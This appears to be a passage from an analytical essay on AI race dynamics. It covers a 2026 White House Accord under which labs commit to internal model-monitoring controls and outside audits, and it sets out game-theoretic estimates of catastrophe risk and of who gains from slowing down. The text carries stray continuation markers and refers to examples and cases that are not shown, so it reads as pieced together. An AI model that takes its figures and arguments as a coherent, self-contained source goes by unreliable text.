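Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Gan, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Its signatories say that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

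The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) notes that the companies reached this agreement despite disagreeing about the scale of the risks. Such companies can agree on audits more easily than on a speed limit, because an audit can be worthwhile even to a company that thinks the danger is small. Critics can reply that the companies agreed because the Accord requires so little of them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

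The Accord provides for something like the safety test in the example, but it doesn't commit the companies to return to mutual care if an auditor finds a serious danger. An audit might still persuade a company to fix a model or delay its release. Without such a response, audits would add a cost without reducing the danger.

Audits could also encourage labs to race faster. Gan models one possible effect of the Accord by raising the share of computing power that each lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, it would fall to about 4 percent. If the audits instead make safety research more productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

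This is a reason to expect less from audits, though not to reject them. In Case 3, an optimist who puts q at 2 percent would still gain from the safety test unless the test made the sides race so recklessly that the danger before testing rose above about 5.8 percent.

### Incumbents and foreign rivals

A slowdown can help whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites warnings from Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. Amodei gives such critics some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

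In the two-sided game, this objection concerns who gains from mutual care. Suppose side 1 is ahead and has an 80 percent chance of coming first under mutual care, but only even odds in an all-out race. Mutual care is then worth 84 to side 1 and 36 to side 2. If both put q at 10 percent, the race is worth 50 to each. Mutual care still has the higher total, 120 compared with 100, but side 2 has good reason to oppose it because it would get 14 less than in the race. In the model, a payment of more than 14 from side 1 would make mutual care the better option for side 2, although competition law might well forbid a company to pay its rival to slow down.

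Protecting established firms could also hurt their customers, who aren't counted in the two sides' total. In the earlier example that counted everyone, q* was 3.75 percent. If slower development also cost customers 30 through higher prices, q* would rise to 5 percent. An analyst who takes this objection seriously needs to estimate how much customers would lose from weaker competition. Even a large loss wouldn't be a reason to oppose outside evaluators or safety tests unless those measures also kept new companies out, for instance because only large firms could afford them.

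Foreign rivals raise a different problem because a national law binds only some of the racers. Amodei would try to coordinate with China while keeping export controls in place, and hopes to preserve the American lead. Lifland replies that the lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so an international agreement will probably be necessary. A wait that is worthwhile if both sides observe it can be a mistake if only one does. A country with a six-month lead could wait 90 days once and still be ahead, but if it waited that long after each new model while its rival kept going, it would have no lead left after the second wait.
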